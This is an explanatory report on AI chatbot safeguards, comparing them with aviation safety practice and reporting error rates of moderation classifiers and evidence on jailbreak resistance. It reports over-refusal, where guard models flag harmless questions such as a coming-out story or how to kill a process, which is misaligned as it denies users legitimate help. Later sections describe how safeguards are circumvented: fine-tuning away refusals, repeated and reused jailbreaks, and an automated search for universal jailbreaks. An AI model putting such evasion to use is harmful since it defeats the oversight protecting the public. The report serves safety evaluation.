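# AI Content Safeguards Compared with Established Safety Standards: Evidence and Maturity

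## What AI safeguards are and what a mature safety practice contains

AI safeguards, often called "guardrails" in the industry, are measures to stop an artificial intelligence system from producing harmful content or helping someone do harm. Most of these systems are chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People can misuse these abilities, for example by having the model draft a letter while posing as a lawyer, so developers add rules, filters and staff to limit misuse.

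Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medicine have spent decades learning how to show sceptical outsiders that a protective measure works. Chatbot developers have had far less time, since ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022. Comparing their safety practices requires a clear description of what AI safeguards do and some agreement on what makes a safety practice mature.

### One request, five layers

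In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan had six parts, including using fake email accounts posing as foreign residents to send complaints to Japanese politicians and using fake social media accounts to stir up pressure over the cost of living. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one of OpenAI's regular reports on misuse, links the user's ChatGPT account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The request is a useful example to follow because OpenAI has published what happened to it.

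The first safeguard against the Takaichi plan was the model's own training, and ChatGPT refused the request. Developers train a model to decline certain requests, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the highly rated ones. The resulting tendency to refuse depends on the text the model is given, which includes the user's message, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions, and it can change only the model's answer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that the company aims for the model to refuse help with violent tactics and planning but still discuss violence for historical or educational purposes, without operational detail.

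An input classifier is a separate program that labels the user's message as allowed or disallowed under a written policy. It can act before the main model answers. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes two designs. Llama Guard, from Meta, is itself a language model that takes the text and the operator's list of categories and predicts which categories the text falls under. NeMo, from Nvidia, converts the message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the stored examples with the closest numbers, and follows the script the operator has attached to them.

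Blocking is the bluntest response to content that a classifier flags. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder one called steering. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system adds to Claude's existing instructions before Claude answers. Anthropic stops the response entirely only in a narrow set of cases. The six-part Takaichi plan would probably have been easy to flag for any classifier with a policy on influence operations, but a request for one rude caption about a politician would be harder to judge.

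An output classifier applies the same technique to the model's answer and can withhold the answer or cut it off. It can catch disguised requests that the input classifier misses, because a request can look innocent while the answer contains the forbidden instructions in plain words. It had nothing to block in the Takaichi case, because the only output was a refusal. It cannot detect harm that does not show in the text. OpenAI also describes a scam operation, very likely based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from its victims. A scammer's translated note about a service fee can look the same as a legitimate one.

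At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. Polishing a report is ordinary office work on its own, but the earlier request makes it evidence of an operation. Monitoring after the fact can connect the two requests because it uses stored conversations and account history. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries to find accounts whose behaviour seems abusive only in aggregate. OpenAI passes flagged conversations to human reviewers and notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

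Monitoring cannot undo an answer that a user has already received. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays a Wall Street Journal report that some users received step-by-step guides before OpenAI suspended their accounts.

The last layer, account enforcement, includes suspension and acts on the person, or at least on the login. OpenAI banned the Takaichi user, for example. Developers can also take milder steps, such as sending a warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes another for the company's newest model, which can be made to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but this is not a count of dangerous users, because the grounds for enforcement include breaches of the terms of service and of regional restrictions.

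A ban also works only if the developer recognises the person when they return. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had already shut down the shooter's first account. It later disclosed in a letter to a Canadian minister that the shooter had used a second one, which its system for catching returning violators had missed. According to WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), the company found the second account only after the police had published the shooter's name.

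Every one of these layers fails some of the time, so developers stack them. *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), calls this strategy defence-in-depth, meaning that if one layer fails, another may still work. Stacking adds less protection when one cause can defeat several layers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

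### Why the layers do not bind a downloaded model

The Takaichi user did not need ChatGPT. His or her status reports referred to locally deployed models, among them DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models. (The campaign seems to have flopped anyway: OpenAI found related YouTube videos with single-digit views.)

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. When a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, every request passes through those servers, where the developer can screen it with classifiers, log it and link it to an account. When the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. The developer doesn't receive those requests, so it can't screen them, review logs of them or close the accounts of people who misuse the model. A company that builds a service on an open-weight model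 can install its own filters, but they cover only that service's users.

A downloaded model does keep its refusal training, which is part of the weights, but the new owner can alter the weights. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of chosen examples, can remove the disposition to refuse, and Bengio and colleagues note that many openly available models have been fine-tuned for that purpose. Researchers have tried to make the removal harder through "unlearning", which aims to suppress harmful knowledge in the finished model, but fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. On the evidence so far, filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to hold up better.

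The exemption covers capable models. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. They also reported that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Claims about how well hosted safeguards perform therefore apply only to hosted systems, and a determined user can choose an open-weight model instead.

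### Two kinds of error

Any safeguard that sorts requests into allowed and disallowed can err by blocking a request it should allow or allowing one it should block. In a hypothetical example, a classifier screens 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the safeguard lets through (10 out of 100, or 10%). The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it blocks or flags (99 out of 9,900, or 1%). Although the false-alarm rate is ten times lower, a human reviewer checking the 189 blocked messages would find that more than half are harmless, because harmless messages are so much more common.

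Reducing one of the two rates tends to raise the other. A classifier typically produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. A lower threshold blocks more harmful messages but also more harmless ones, so neither rate is very informative alone. For example, a filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests with cyber jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get past a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's own refusals therefore have a miss rate of 8.5% on that set of prompts. In the same announcement, OpenAI warns that the safeguards around Astra will sometimes block legitimate work, but it doesn't report how often.

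The ten harmful messages in the table's "let through" column would also be hard to count outside a test. Testers can count them because someone labelled every message beforehand. In live traffic, such messages look like ordinary use, and the developer learns of them only if another layer detects them or the news reports them.

### Six questions about maturity

Bengio and colleagues trace the doubt about how well current safeguards work partly to a shortage of shared metrics for their maturity and real-world performance. "Mature" is a loose word. Six questions, which one can put to any safety practice, give it some content:

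1. Is the requirement written down, precisely enough for two people to agree on whether a product meets it?
2. Is the failure rate measured?
3. Is the test as hard as real use, including the worst conditions the product will meet?
4. Does an independent party check the work, with access to the evidence and nothing to gain from a pass?
5. Is a changed product approved again, or does the old approval carry over to something new?
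6. Are failures recorded and investigated, so that the next product benefits?

The questions concern the practice rather than any single product, because a careful organisation can still ship a bad product and a careless one can avoid doing so for years by luck.

Airborne software development addresses all six. Its main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and which aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept as a route to approval. Engineers assign each piece of software a level based on the consequences of failure, from A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet, from 71 at level A to none at level E. Developers write down what the software must do, refine that into detailed requirements, and trace the code back to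 them to find any code that no requirement calls for.

Regulators set numerical failure-rate targets for aircraft systems, on the order of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours for a large airliner. No test programme could run long enough to observe such a rate in software, so DO-178C requires measurable evidence of thoroughness instead. At level A, for instance, tests must show that each condition in a branching decision can change the outcome by itself. Such evidence is a proxy for a low failure rate, and confidence in it rests more on the industry's record than on proof.

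Testers work from the written requirements, give the software both normal and abnormal inputs, and run at least some tests on the actual flight computer or a close equivalent. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must verify much of the work, and the aviation authority or its delegates can examine the evidence before approval. After a modification, the developer analyses what the change affects, repeats the relevant verification and gets the changed version approved, through a lighter or heavier procedure depending on the stakes. Developers log problems from early in the project. Once the aircraft is in service, manufacturers must report specified kinds of failure to the authority, and state investigators look into accidents.

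Dong and colleagues cite DO-178C, its predecessor, and the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 as models for how developers should build guardrails. They also point out that problems often begin with the requirements, because rules differ between countries and the requirements for a guardrail can conflict. A requirement for flight software might state the angle a control surface must reach and how quickly. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a requirement that the model refuse help that "could meaningfully enable violence", a boundary the company calls subtle and keeps refining.

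### The trouble with the word "guardrail"

Even if a requirement is perfectly written, someone still has to prove that the system meets it. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, and colleagues address this problem in a white paper, *AI Guardrails*. *New white paper* (2024), the university's 20 December announcement of the paper, suggests that the popular image of guardrails may be "over-simplistic".

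They object to the word because it implies a strength that can be calculated. A highway engineer can use a lorry's mass, speed and angle of impact to calculate whether a given steel rail will hold. Nobody has a comparable method for calculating, from a language model's weights and the wording of a request, how well a safeguard will hold against that request.

Road engineers crash-test their rails, and AI developers also run tests. A crash test checks a theory that also covers lorries that were never tested, whereas a chatbot test gives a rate for the prompts in the test, and applying that rate to other prompts takes judgement. The white paper is older than the descriptions of layered systems that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 and 2026, but the argument still holds because those descriptions add layers and test results without adding a calculation.

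McDermid and colleagues distinguish between controls inside the model, such as refusal training, and controls outside it, such as classifiers, monitoring and account enforcement. A developer can specify, test and replace an outside control without retraining the model. If the control is simple enough, conventional analysis is enough to assess it, as with a program that compares uploaded images with the digital fingerprints of known abuse material.

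A control outside the model is not necessarily a different kind of system, though. Anthropic builds its classifiers out of Claude models, so their behavior is as hard to calculate as that of the model they check. The boundary between internal and external controls is also less clear than it was. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes probes that read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. In Anthropic's tests, the probes caught things the external classifier missed, and vice versa.

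The York group also borrows a five-step hierarchy of controls from safety engineering. The usual workplace version ranks the steps from most to least dependable: eliminating the hazard, substituting something less hazardous, adding engineering controls that separate people from the hazard, setting administrative rules, and providing protective equipment. The group's example is a triage chatbot, which asks patients about their symptoms and advises how urgently they need care. The hazard is that it could tell someone having a heart attack to wait.

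The steps apply to such a system roughly as follows. Elimination means the chatbot no longer decides how urgent a case is and only collects symptoms for a nurse. Substitution means determining urgency with a fixed questionnaire that clinicians have approved. An engineering control might be a separate program that routes every mention of chest pain to an emergency line, regardless of the model's output. An administrative control might be a rule that a nurse reads each transcript within the hour. The lowest step, equivalent to protective equipment such as a hard hat, is a notice telling patients to call an ambulance if they feel worse.

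Most of what developers do about harmful content falls in the middle of this ranking or lower. Classifiers are engineering controls, while human review and bans are administrative controls. Filtering the training data comes closest to elimination, and Bengio and colleagues consider it more promising against complex harms such as weapons development than against merely offensive text. Training datasets are so large that filtering them completely is hard. Filtering also has a commercial cost, because customers pay for the same coding skill that would help an attacker. OpenAI kept the dangerous skill in Astra but restricted who could use it, at first opening the model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

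## Error rates of moderation classifiers

The classifier is the easiest of the five layers to test by itself. It takes a text and returns a label, so a tester can run it on a few thousand messages without the chatbot it protects and count the mistakes.

Measuring a moderation classifier's error rate requires a policy that defines which verdicts are wrong, and example texts that people have labelled under that policy. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes how the gaming platform Roblox made its set of examples. Roblox's policy has 25 categories, including terrorism, profanity and soliciting donations. Staff wrote prompts to provoke a model into bad answers, and three policy experts labelled each answer. A label stood only if at least two of them agreed. The set has 2,872 examples, but only 14 concern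 child exploitation, so a single changed verdict in that category moves its miss rate by about seven percentage points.

The tester also has to fix the threshold, the score at which the system acts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a guard for chatbots' answers whose base version flags an answer if one score reaches 0.91 or three in a row reach 0.86. A hypothetical guard scoring 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages might catch 60 harmful messages and flag 2 harmless ones at a threshold of 0.9, but catch 85 and flag 12 at 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches 25 more harmful messages and raises 10 more false alarms, without making the guard any better at telling the two kinds of message apart. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed message does.

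### One test for ten models

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested ten models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven public collections of labelled text. Half the items from each collection were harmful, and each model had to decide whether to flag each item. The items include insults, harmful requests, descriptions of immoral acts and some jailbreak-style prompts, but most aren't attempts to fool a filter.

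Six of the models are general-purpose models with downloadable weights. The other four are guards, or models trained for moderation: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, Nvidia's Aegis, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. Hu left the immoral acts out of the guards' comparison because content filters aren't meant to judge whether someone behaved badly.

| Model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
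|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Aegis | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| General-purpose models (average) | 18.2% | 32.9% |

WildGuard misses fewer harmful items than Aegis and raises fewer false alarms. Compared with Llama Guard 3, it misses roughly a third as many harmful items but raises roughly three times as many false alarms. ShieldGemma scores very poorly, partly because Google's policy for it covers only four types of harm, while one of the collections has 14. Many of the items it misses fall outside that policy.

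The general-purpose models varied widely around their average. Across all seven collections, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. For reference, Hu also ran OpenAI's more recent gpt-5.4-mini, which flagged 10% and missed 19%.

Some of these rates depend heavily on how the answer options are labelled. Hu's prompt used A for "flag" and B for "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters but kept the content and policy the same, OLMo's false-alarm rate on the immoral acts rose from 3% to 73% and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. The dedicated guards may not have this weakness because they answer in their own fixed formats, but anyone who builds a moderator by prompting an ordinary model should test for it.

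False alarms also harm users. In one harmless test item, someone described how hard and how freeing it was to come out to their parents. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged it. XSTest, one of the collections in the test, includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of these questions, and even Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate of the six models, flagged 28%. A person who is refused after asking such a question may conclude that the subject is off limits. Hu does not break down the results by group or dialect, so it is unclear whether some people are falsely flagged more often than others.

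### Newer guards

All four guards date from 2024, and newer guards were trained on far more examples. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark paper that catalogues guards, lists about 14,000 training examples for the first Llama Guard in 2023, 1.19 million for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard in 2025 and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard in 2026.

The extra data has not produced an obvious leap. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, ran old and new guards on the same 1,785 answers from eight benchmarks. Their error counts work out to these rates:

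| Guard | Year | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2024 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 28.8% | 20.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | 30.5% | 23.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | 31.6% | 8.3% |

Llama Guard 4 improves on its predecessor by two or three points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard raises far fewer false alarms than the others but misses almost a third of the harmful answers. Several of the eight benchmarks consist of jailbreak attempts, so these aren't rates for ordinary conversation. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) reports even higher miss rates, 46% for Qwen3Guard and 49% for gpt-oss-safeguard, but on datasets made up largely of attacks.

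Llama Guard 3's false-alarm rate is five times higher in the second table than in the first. The two teams used different items, and Suleymanov's group judged only chatbots' answers. A false-alarm rate therefore depends on both the guard and the test set.

Papers on guards often report neither error rate and give an F1 score instead. F1 combines the miss rate with the share of flags that are correct:

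F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

*HaloGuard 2.0*, a paper from the developers of the HaloGuard classifier, compares it with a rival, gpt-oss-safeguard, on six benchmarks of chatbot answers. HaloGuard's average F1 score is 83%, and gpt-oss-safeguard's is 81%, where a perfect classifier would score 100%. The two-point difference is small compared with the variation between benchmarks, on which gpt-oss-safeguard scores from 64% to 94%. F1 also does not show whether a classifier tends to miss harm or to block innocent users.

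### Confidence and accuracy

A guard's score can be read as a probability only if the guard is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the verdicts a calibrated guard gives with 90% confidence, 90% are right. Hu sorted each model's verdicts into ten bands of confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more verdicts. The average gap was 37 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and smaller for the guards, ranging from 8 points (Aegis) to 18 (ShieldGemma).

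All six general-purpose models were overconfident. A simple correction called temperature scaling reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It divides every log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability) by one constant, which the developer chooses on labelled data. For Llama-3.1-8B the best constant was 9, which turns a stated confidence of 99% into about 62%.

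Dividing all the log-odds by the same number did not change any verdicts, because it kept every item in the same order and on the same side of 50%. Good calibration also does not guarantee a low error rate. OLMo had the smallest calibration error of the five models that Hu ranked, but it missed more than half of the harmful items.

A model's confidence is more useful for deciding which verdicts a person should check. If human reviewers take the half of the items on which the model is least confident, the error rate on the rest falls from 17% to 8% for Gemma-2-9B. For OLMo it falls only from 32% to 25%, because OLMo makes many of its mistakes with high confidence.

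### One million messages

Half of the items in Hu's test are harmful. The share in real traffic is much smaller, so a flagged message is less likely to be harmful there than in the test. Suppose a chatbot receives one million messages, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, and screens them with a guard that has Llama Guard 3's rates from the first table.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
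| Harmful | 655 | 345 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 47,952 | 951,048 | 999,000 |

The guard flags 48,607 messages, and 655 of those flags (about 1.3%) are correct. On a test split evenly between harmful and harmless messages, 93% of its flags would be correct. Its F1 score would be about 77% on that test and 2.6% on these messages, even with the same false positive and false negative rates.

A reviewer who spent one minute on each flag would need 810 hours to find the 655 correct ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 4.8% to about 0.07%, or one in 1,500 harmless messages. Hu's comparison of guards used about 600 harmless items, too few to confirm a rate that low even if a guard flagged none of them.

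The same shift also worsens calibration. Suppose a guard's scores are perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, so that nine in ten messages scored 90% are harmful. If only one in 1,000 messages in traffic is harmful, and the scores within each class are distributed as before, the odds that a message scored 90% is harmful fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

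Replacing the guard with WildGuard would catch another 236 harmful messages and add about 83,000 false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 350 times as much damage as a false alarm. Most people would accept that many extra false alarms to catch instructions for making a nerve agent, but probably not to catch swearing. It therefore makes little sense to use a single threshold or a single response for all kinds of content. An operator can tolerate 48,000 false alarms if a flag only triggers a second, more expensive check, but not if it closes the user's account.

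### From the benchmark to live traffic

The 48,000 figure is a guess, because it applies a benchmark rate to messages the benchmark doesn't contain. It may well be too high. Many of the harmless items in Hu's test were chosen because they confuse filters, while most people ask chatbots about everyday topics such as recipes and spreadsheets. The miss rate could be too high or too low. Hu's items are single exchanges in English, and real requests for harmful help may be vaguer or spread over many messages.

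Measuring the live miss rate directly is laborious. In the example, the guard let through about 951,000 messages, of which 345 were misses. A random sample of 10,000 messages that it let through would contain three or four misses on average. A decent estimate would require reading hundreds of thousands of messages, and at that scale the readers' own mistakes would outnumber the misses.

Often no one is allowed to read customers' messages. Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft point out that contracts and privacy rules can forbid a provider to inspect or even keep them. The operator then knows what the classifier decided but not whether it was right. As a partial remedy, they had a second model estimate whether each decision was correct. They set up this model with labelled public data and each time tested it on a dataset it hadn't seen.

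The average gains are encouraging, but the results are inconsistent. Trusting every verdict from IBM's Granite Guardian gave the right answer 58% of the time, while using the second model to decide which verdicts to trust gave the right answer 84% of the time. For Qwen3Guard, the best version gained 11 points on average but helped on only 6 of the 13 datasets. An operator with no labels of its own can't tell whether its traffic resembles those six datasets or the other seven.

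### Disputed labels

Error rates are accurate only if the labels are right. Suleymanov and colleagues examined cases where a benchmark's label disagreed with their own system, in which AI models use a written policy to argue over an answer. They changed a label only if all three human auditors agreed with the system. They relabeled 14.7% of the items from BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot answers, and 14.4% of those from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

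One answer that the paper lists as mislabelled explained how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. The benchmark labelled it safe, but the paper classes it as harmful misinformation.

The procedure favours the system that started it. Auditors never saw items that the label and the system both got wrong, so the audit could only move labels towards the system's classifications. The miss rate of the system's best version fell from 13.8% to 7.3%. But WildGuard, which played no part in the audit, improved almost as much, from 11.8% to 6.5%, and gpt-oss-safeguard went from 31.6% to 26.4%. The old labels probably made several guards look worse than they were, at least under the policy the auditors used.

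Hu's labels have a similar weakness. Two AI models from different companies relabelled 150 of the items without seeing the official labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with the official labels at 0.89 and 0.87. On the 25 items from the Aegis collection, they agreed with each other at 0.91 but with the official labels at only 0.68 and 0.61. With so few items, this is only a hint that the Aegis labels follow an unusual policy, and it doesn't measure how many are wrong.

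### Familiar questions

The training data for WildGuard and Aegis overlaps with the test collections of the same names, which Hu's averages include. About a quarter of the items in Suleymanov's comparison also come from WildGuard's benchmark. WildGuard's low miss rates in both tables are therefore partly due to testing on data similar to its training data, though it is hard to say how much.

Training and test data can overlap without sharing identical items. Roblox trained its guard on data from Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails, then tested it on sets from the same three families. Even if no sentence appears twice, the same people wrote each family's training and test data under the same policy, and a guard can learn their habits.

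Outsiders could check for overlap between training and test data if developers published their training data. But according to *TRACE*, Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and all four generations of Llama Guard were trained wholly or partly on in-house data. A test set that the developer has never seen would avoid this problem, provided it stays private, since a published set can end up in the next guard's training data.

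### Jargon and other languages

In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction that a lender makes to an asset's value to allow for risk, so a request for ways to hide high haircuts is a request for help misleading someone about money. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) introduced a test of 2,275 such items from finance, medicine and law, and compared moderation classifiers' scores on it with their averages on ordinary benchmarks.

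| F1 on users' prompts | Ordinary benchmarks | Specialised test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 36.7 | 0.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 68.4 | 17.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9 | 71.1 |
| Aegis (stricter version) | 75.5 | 82.9 |
| WildGuard | 84.2 | 84.4 |

Specialised language defeats some guards but not others. When classifying chatbots' answers rather than users' prompts, Llama Guard 3 did better on the specialised test than on the ordinary ones. ShieldGemma's collapse, at the top of the table, is partly explained by the categories it covers. It looks for dangerous content, hate, harassment and sexual material, while much of what Choi's group counts as harmful is fraud or unqualified advice. A filter with no rule against bad financial advice will miss it even in plain English.

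ExpGuard, the team's own guard model, scored 93.3 on the specialised prompts, but its training data came from the same process as the test data. When the team removed the specialised part of the training data, the score dropped to 85.3, about the same as WildGuard's. The labels also call for some caution. Authors with banking experience checked the financial labels, but for medicine and law the team relied on a majority vote of three AI models. One financial prompt labelled harmful is a question about how to make a risk-free profit by betting with several bookmakers at once, which the team acknowledges isn't always illegal.

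There is less evidence on languages other than English. Hu's and Choi's tests are in English only. *Exstill* (2026) compares guards in English and five other languages, and one of its guards stays within a point of Qwen3Guard's F1 in both groups. This doesn't establish that either guard is as good in the other five languages as in English, because both could get worse by a similar amount. Suleymanov and colleagues traced a few wrong labels in one benchmark to an automated check that had passed harmful answers, some of them not in English, as harmless. A guard that makes the same mistake on those answers is scored as correct.

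Moderation systems that first translate messages into English, as x-Guard does, can also fail in translation. In Suleymanov's set-up, the translator processed only the first few hundred words of a message, so the classifier never received the rest.

### When an error is a disagreement

A nurse might ask a chatbot what dose of a common painkiller would kill an adult in order to judge whether a patient is in danger. Someone planning suicide could type the same question, and the classifier has only the text to distinguish between them.

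A hospital chatbot's policy should allow some questions that a homework app for teenagers might forbid. Flagging such a question is a false alarm at the hospital, while letting it through is a miss if the app forbids it. A moderation classifier can therefore return the same score in both places and be right in one and wrong in the other. More training won't remove this kind of error, because it comes from the difference in policy rather than a misreading of the question.

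Published comparisons contain many such cases. In Suleymanov's experiments, the policy for Llama Guard 4 prohibits all professional medical advice, while the one for gpt-oss-safeguard allows general medical information with a suitable warning. An answer to the nurse could easily violate one policy and satisfy the other, yet both guards' verdicts are scored against the same label. Suleymanov's team notes that many of its label changes reflect policy differences and don't prove the original benchmark wrong.

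Moderation classifiers such as gpt-oss-safeguard take the operator's policy as input along with each message, so a hospital and a school can use the same model under different rules. Nandwana and colleagues designed Roblox's classifier for the same purpose, because talk of dating that suits a product for adults may be inappropriate in one for children. This flexibility makes the classifiers more useful, but a published error rate applies only to the policy used in the test. A hospital that writes its own policy has to collect its own examples and have clinicians label them to measure the error rate.

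Labellers sometimes disagree even when they apply the same written policy. Suleymanov and colleagues had three people label 850 answers under one policy. The labels were unanimous for 88% of the answers on average, but for only 64% where the original request had hidden its purpose behind indirect clues. A majority vote turns each split into a single label, so a classifier that matches the minority label is scored as having made a miss or a false alarm. Reporting the split items separately would take almost no extra work.

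## Resistance to deliberate evasion

The error rates of moderation classifiers are averages over messages that a tester picked, but an attacker picks their own messages and can keep trying until one gets through. A classifier that misses 1% of harmful messages on average may miss almost all of those written by someone who has found a weak spot, and the average doesn't show whether it has one.

### One per cent, a hundred times

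If each attempt to get a forbidden answer succeeds independently with probability p, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. At 0.1% per attempt, a 63% chance takes 1,000 attempts, which a script can send in an afternoon, so the lower rate only delays the attacker.

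Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can err in either direction. Sending an identical message a hundred times may produce a hundred identical refusals. An attacker who learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed on the hundredth attempt than on the first. If the developer suspends an account after ten suspicious messages, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has only about a 10% chance of success before needing a new account.

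The formula also leaves out reuse. Someone who finds a wording that works can often apply it to other requests and share it with other people. Testers therefore look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests in a domain. Studies differ on how many requests a jailbreak must work on, and how good the answers must be, for it to count as universal.

### Attack success rate

The most common measure of resistance is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that end in a disallowed answer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, reports this rate for eight open-weight systems. The team gave each system 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime and defamation, and then gave it the same requests rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of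 unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the rewritten ones.

Results varied widely between systems around this overall rise of 7.57 percentage points. The three smallest got worse by about 21 points on average, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues can't yet explain the improvement in those three. The systems may have recognised the attacks and refused, which would show a safeguard working. They may instead have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the program that judged the answers may have misread them, and neither would be evidence of a working safeguard.

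Attacks also affected some hazards more than others. Plain requests about violent crime drew unsafe answers 1.56% of the time (3 of 192). Under attack, the rate rose to 16.67%, the largest increase of any hazard. A developer who tested only plain requests would have concluded that violent crime was the best defended of the eleven hazards.

An attack success rate depends heavily on which attacks the tester includes. In the MLCommons results, average success rates ranged from 12% to 35.7% across different kinds of attack. Dropping the weakest kinds would raise the overall figure without any change to the systems, and a real attacker would drop them. Researchers also define success differently. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others count only an answer that serves the harmful purpose.

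These choices make it hard to track progress over time. An earlier version of the same benchmark showed a rise of 19.8 points, but it used different systems, requests, attacks and judges. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller rise as an improvement in safety.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Unlike an attack success rate, this measure shows how hard the attacker had to work. The institute, a government body, has tested the safeguards of leading developers, often in partnership with them. Its experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

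The time needed to get past safeguards has grown, at least for the best-defended systems. The institute compares two leading models released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological weapons and similar misuse. An expert got past the first model's safeguards in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak.

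The seven-hour figure applies to a well-defended system in a well-defended subject. Jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to find, even on the same model, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. Basic, widely available attacks worked on other recent systems. Safeguards also don't seem to improve automatically as models become more capable. Using results from a public attack competition, the institute found that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness between models. It attributes most of the variation to how much effort developers put into their defences.

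The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is easy to understand but noisy as a measure. The comparison covers two systems, and the institute doesn't report how much the time varies between experts. Someone who tried the right idea first might have needed one hour instead of seven. The measure also leaves out people who copy a jailbreak that someone else discovered. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, but a novice who finds one on a forum needs only a few minutes.

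### The price of a jailbreak

Computing costs are easier to compare than people's time, because a program can repeat the same search on every model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a team led from the research organisation FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used such a search to estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They tested the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026.

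They assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and built 1,500 combinations of them. A program drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks a system to test it) put together the other 500. The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

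Every combination was first tested on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half were tested on 24 more, and those that remained after that were tested on all 72. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

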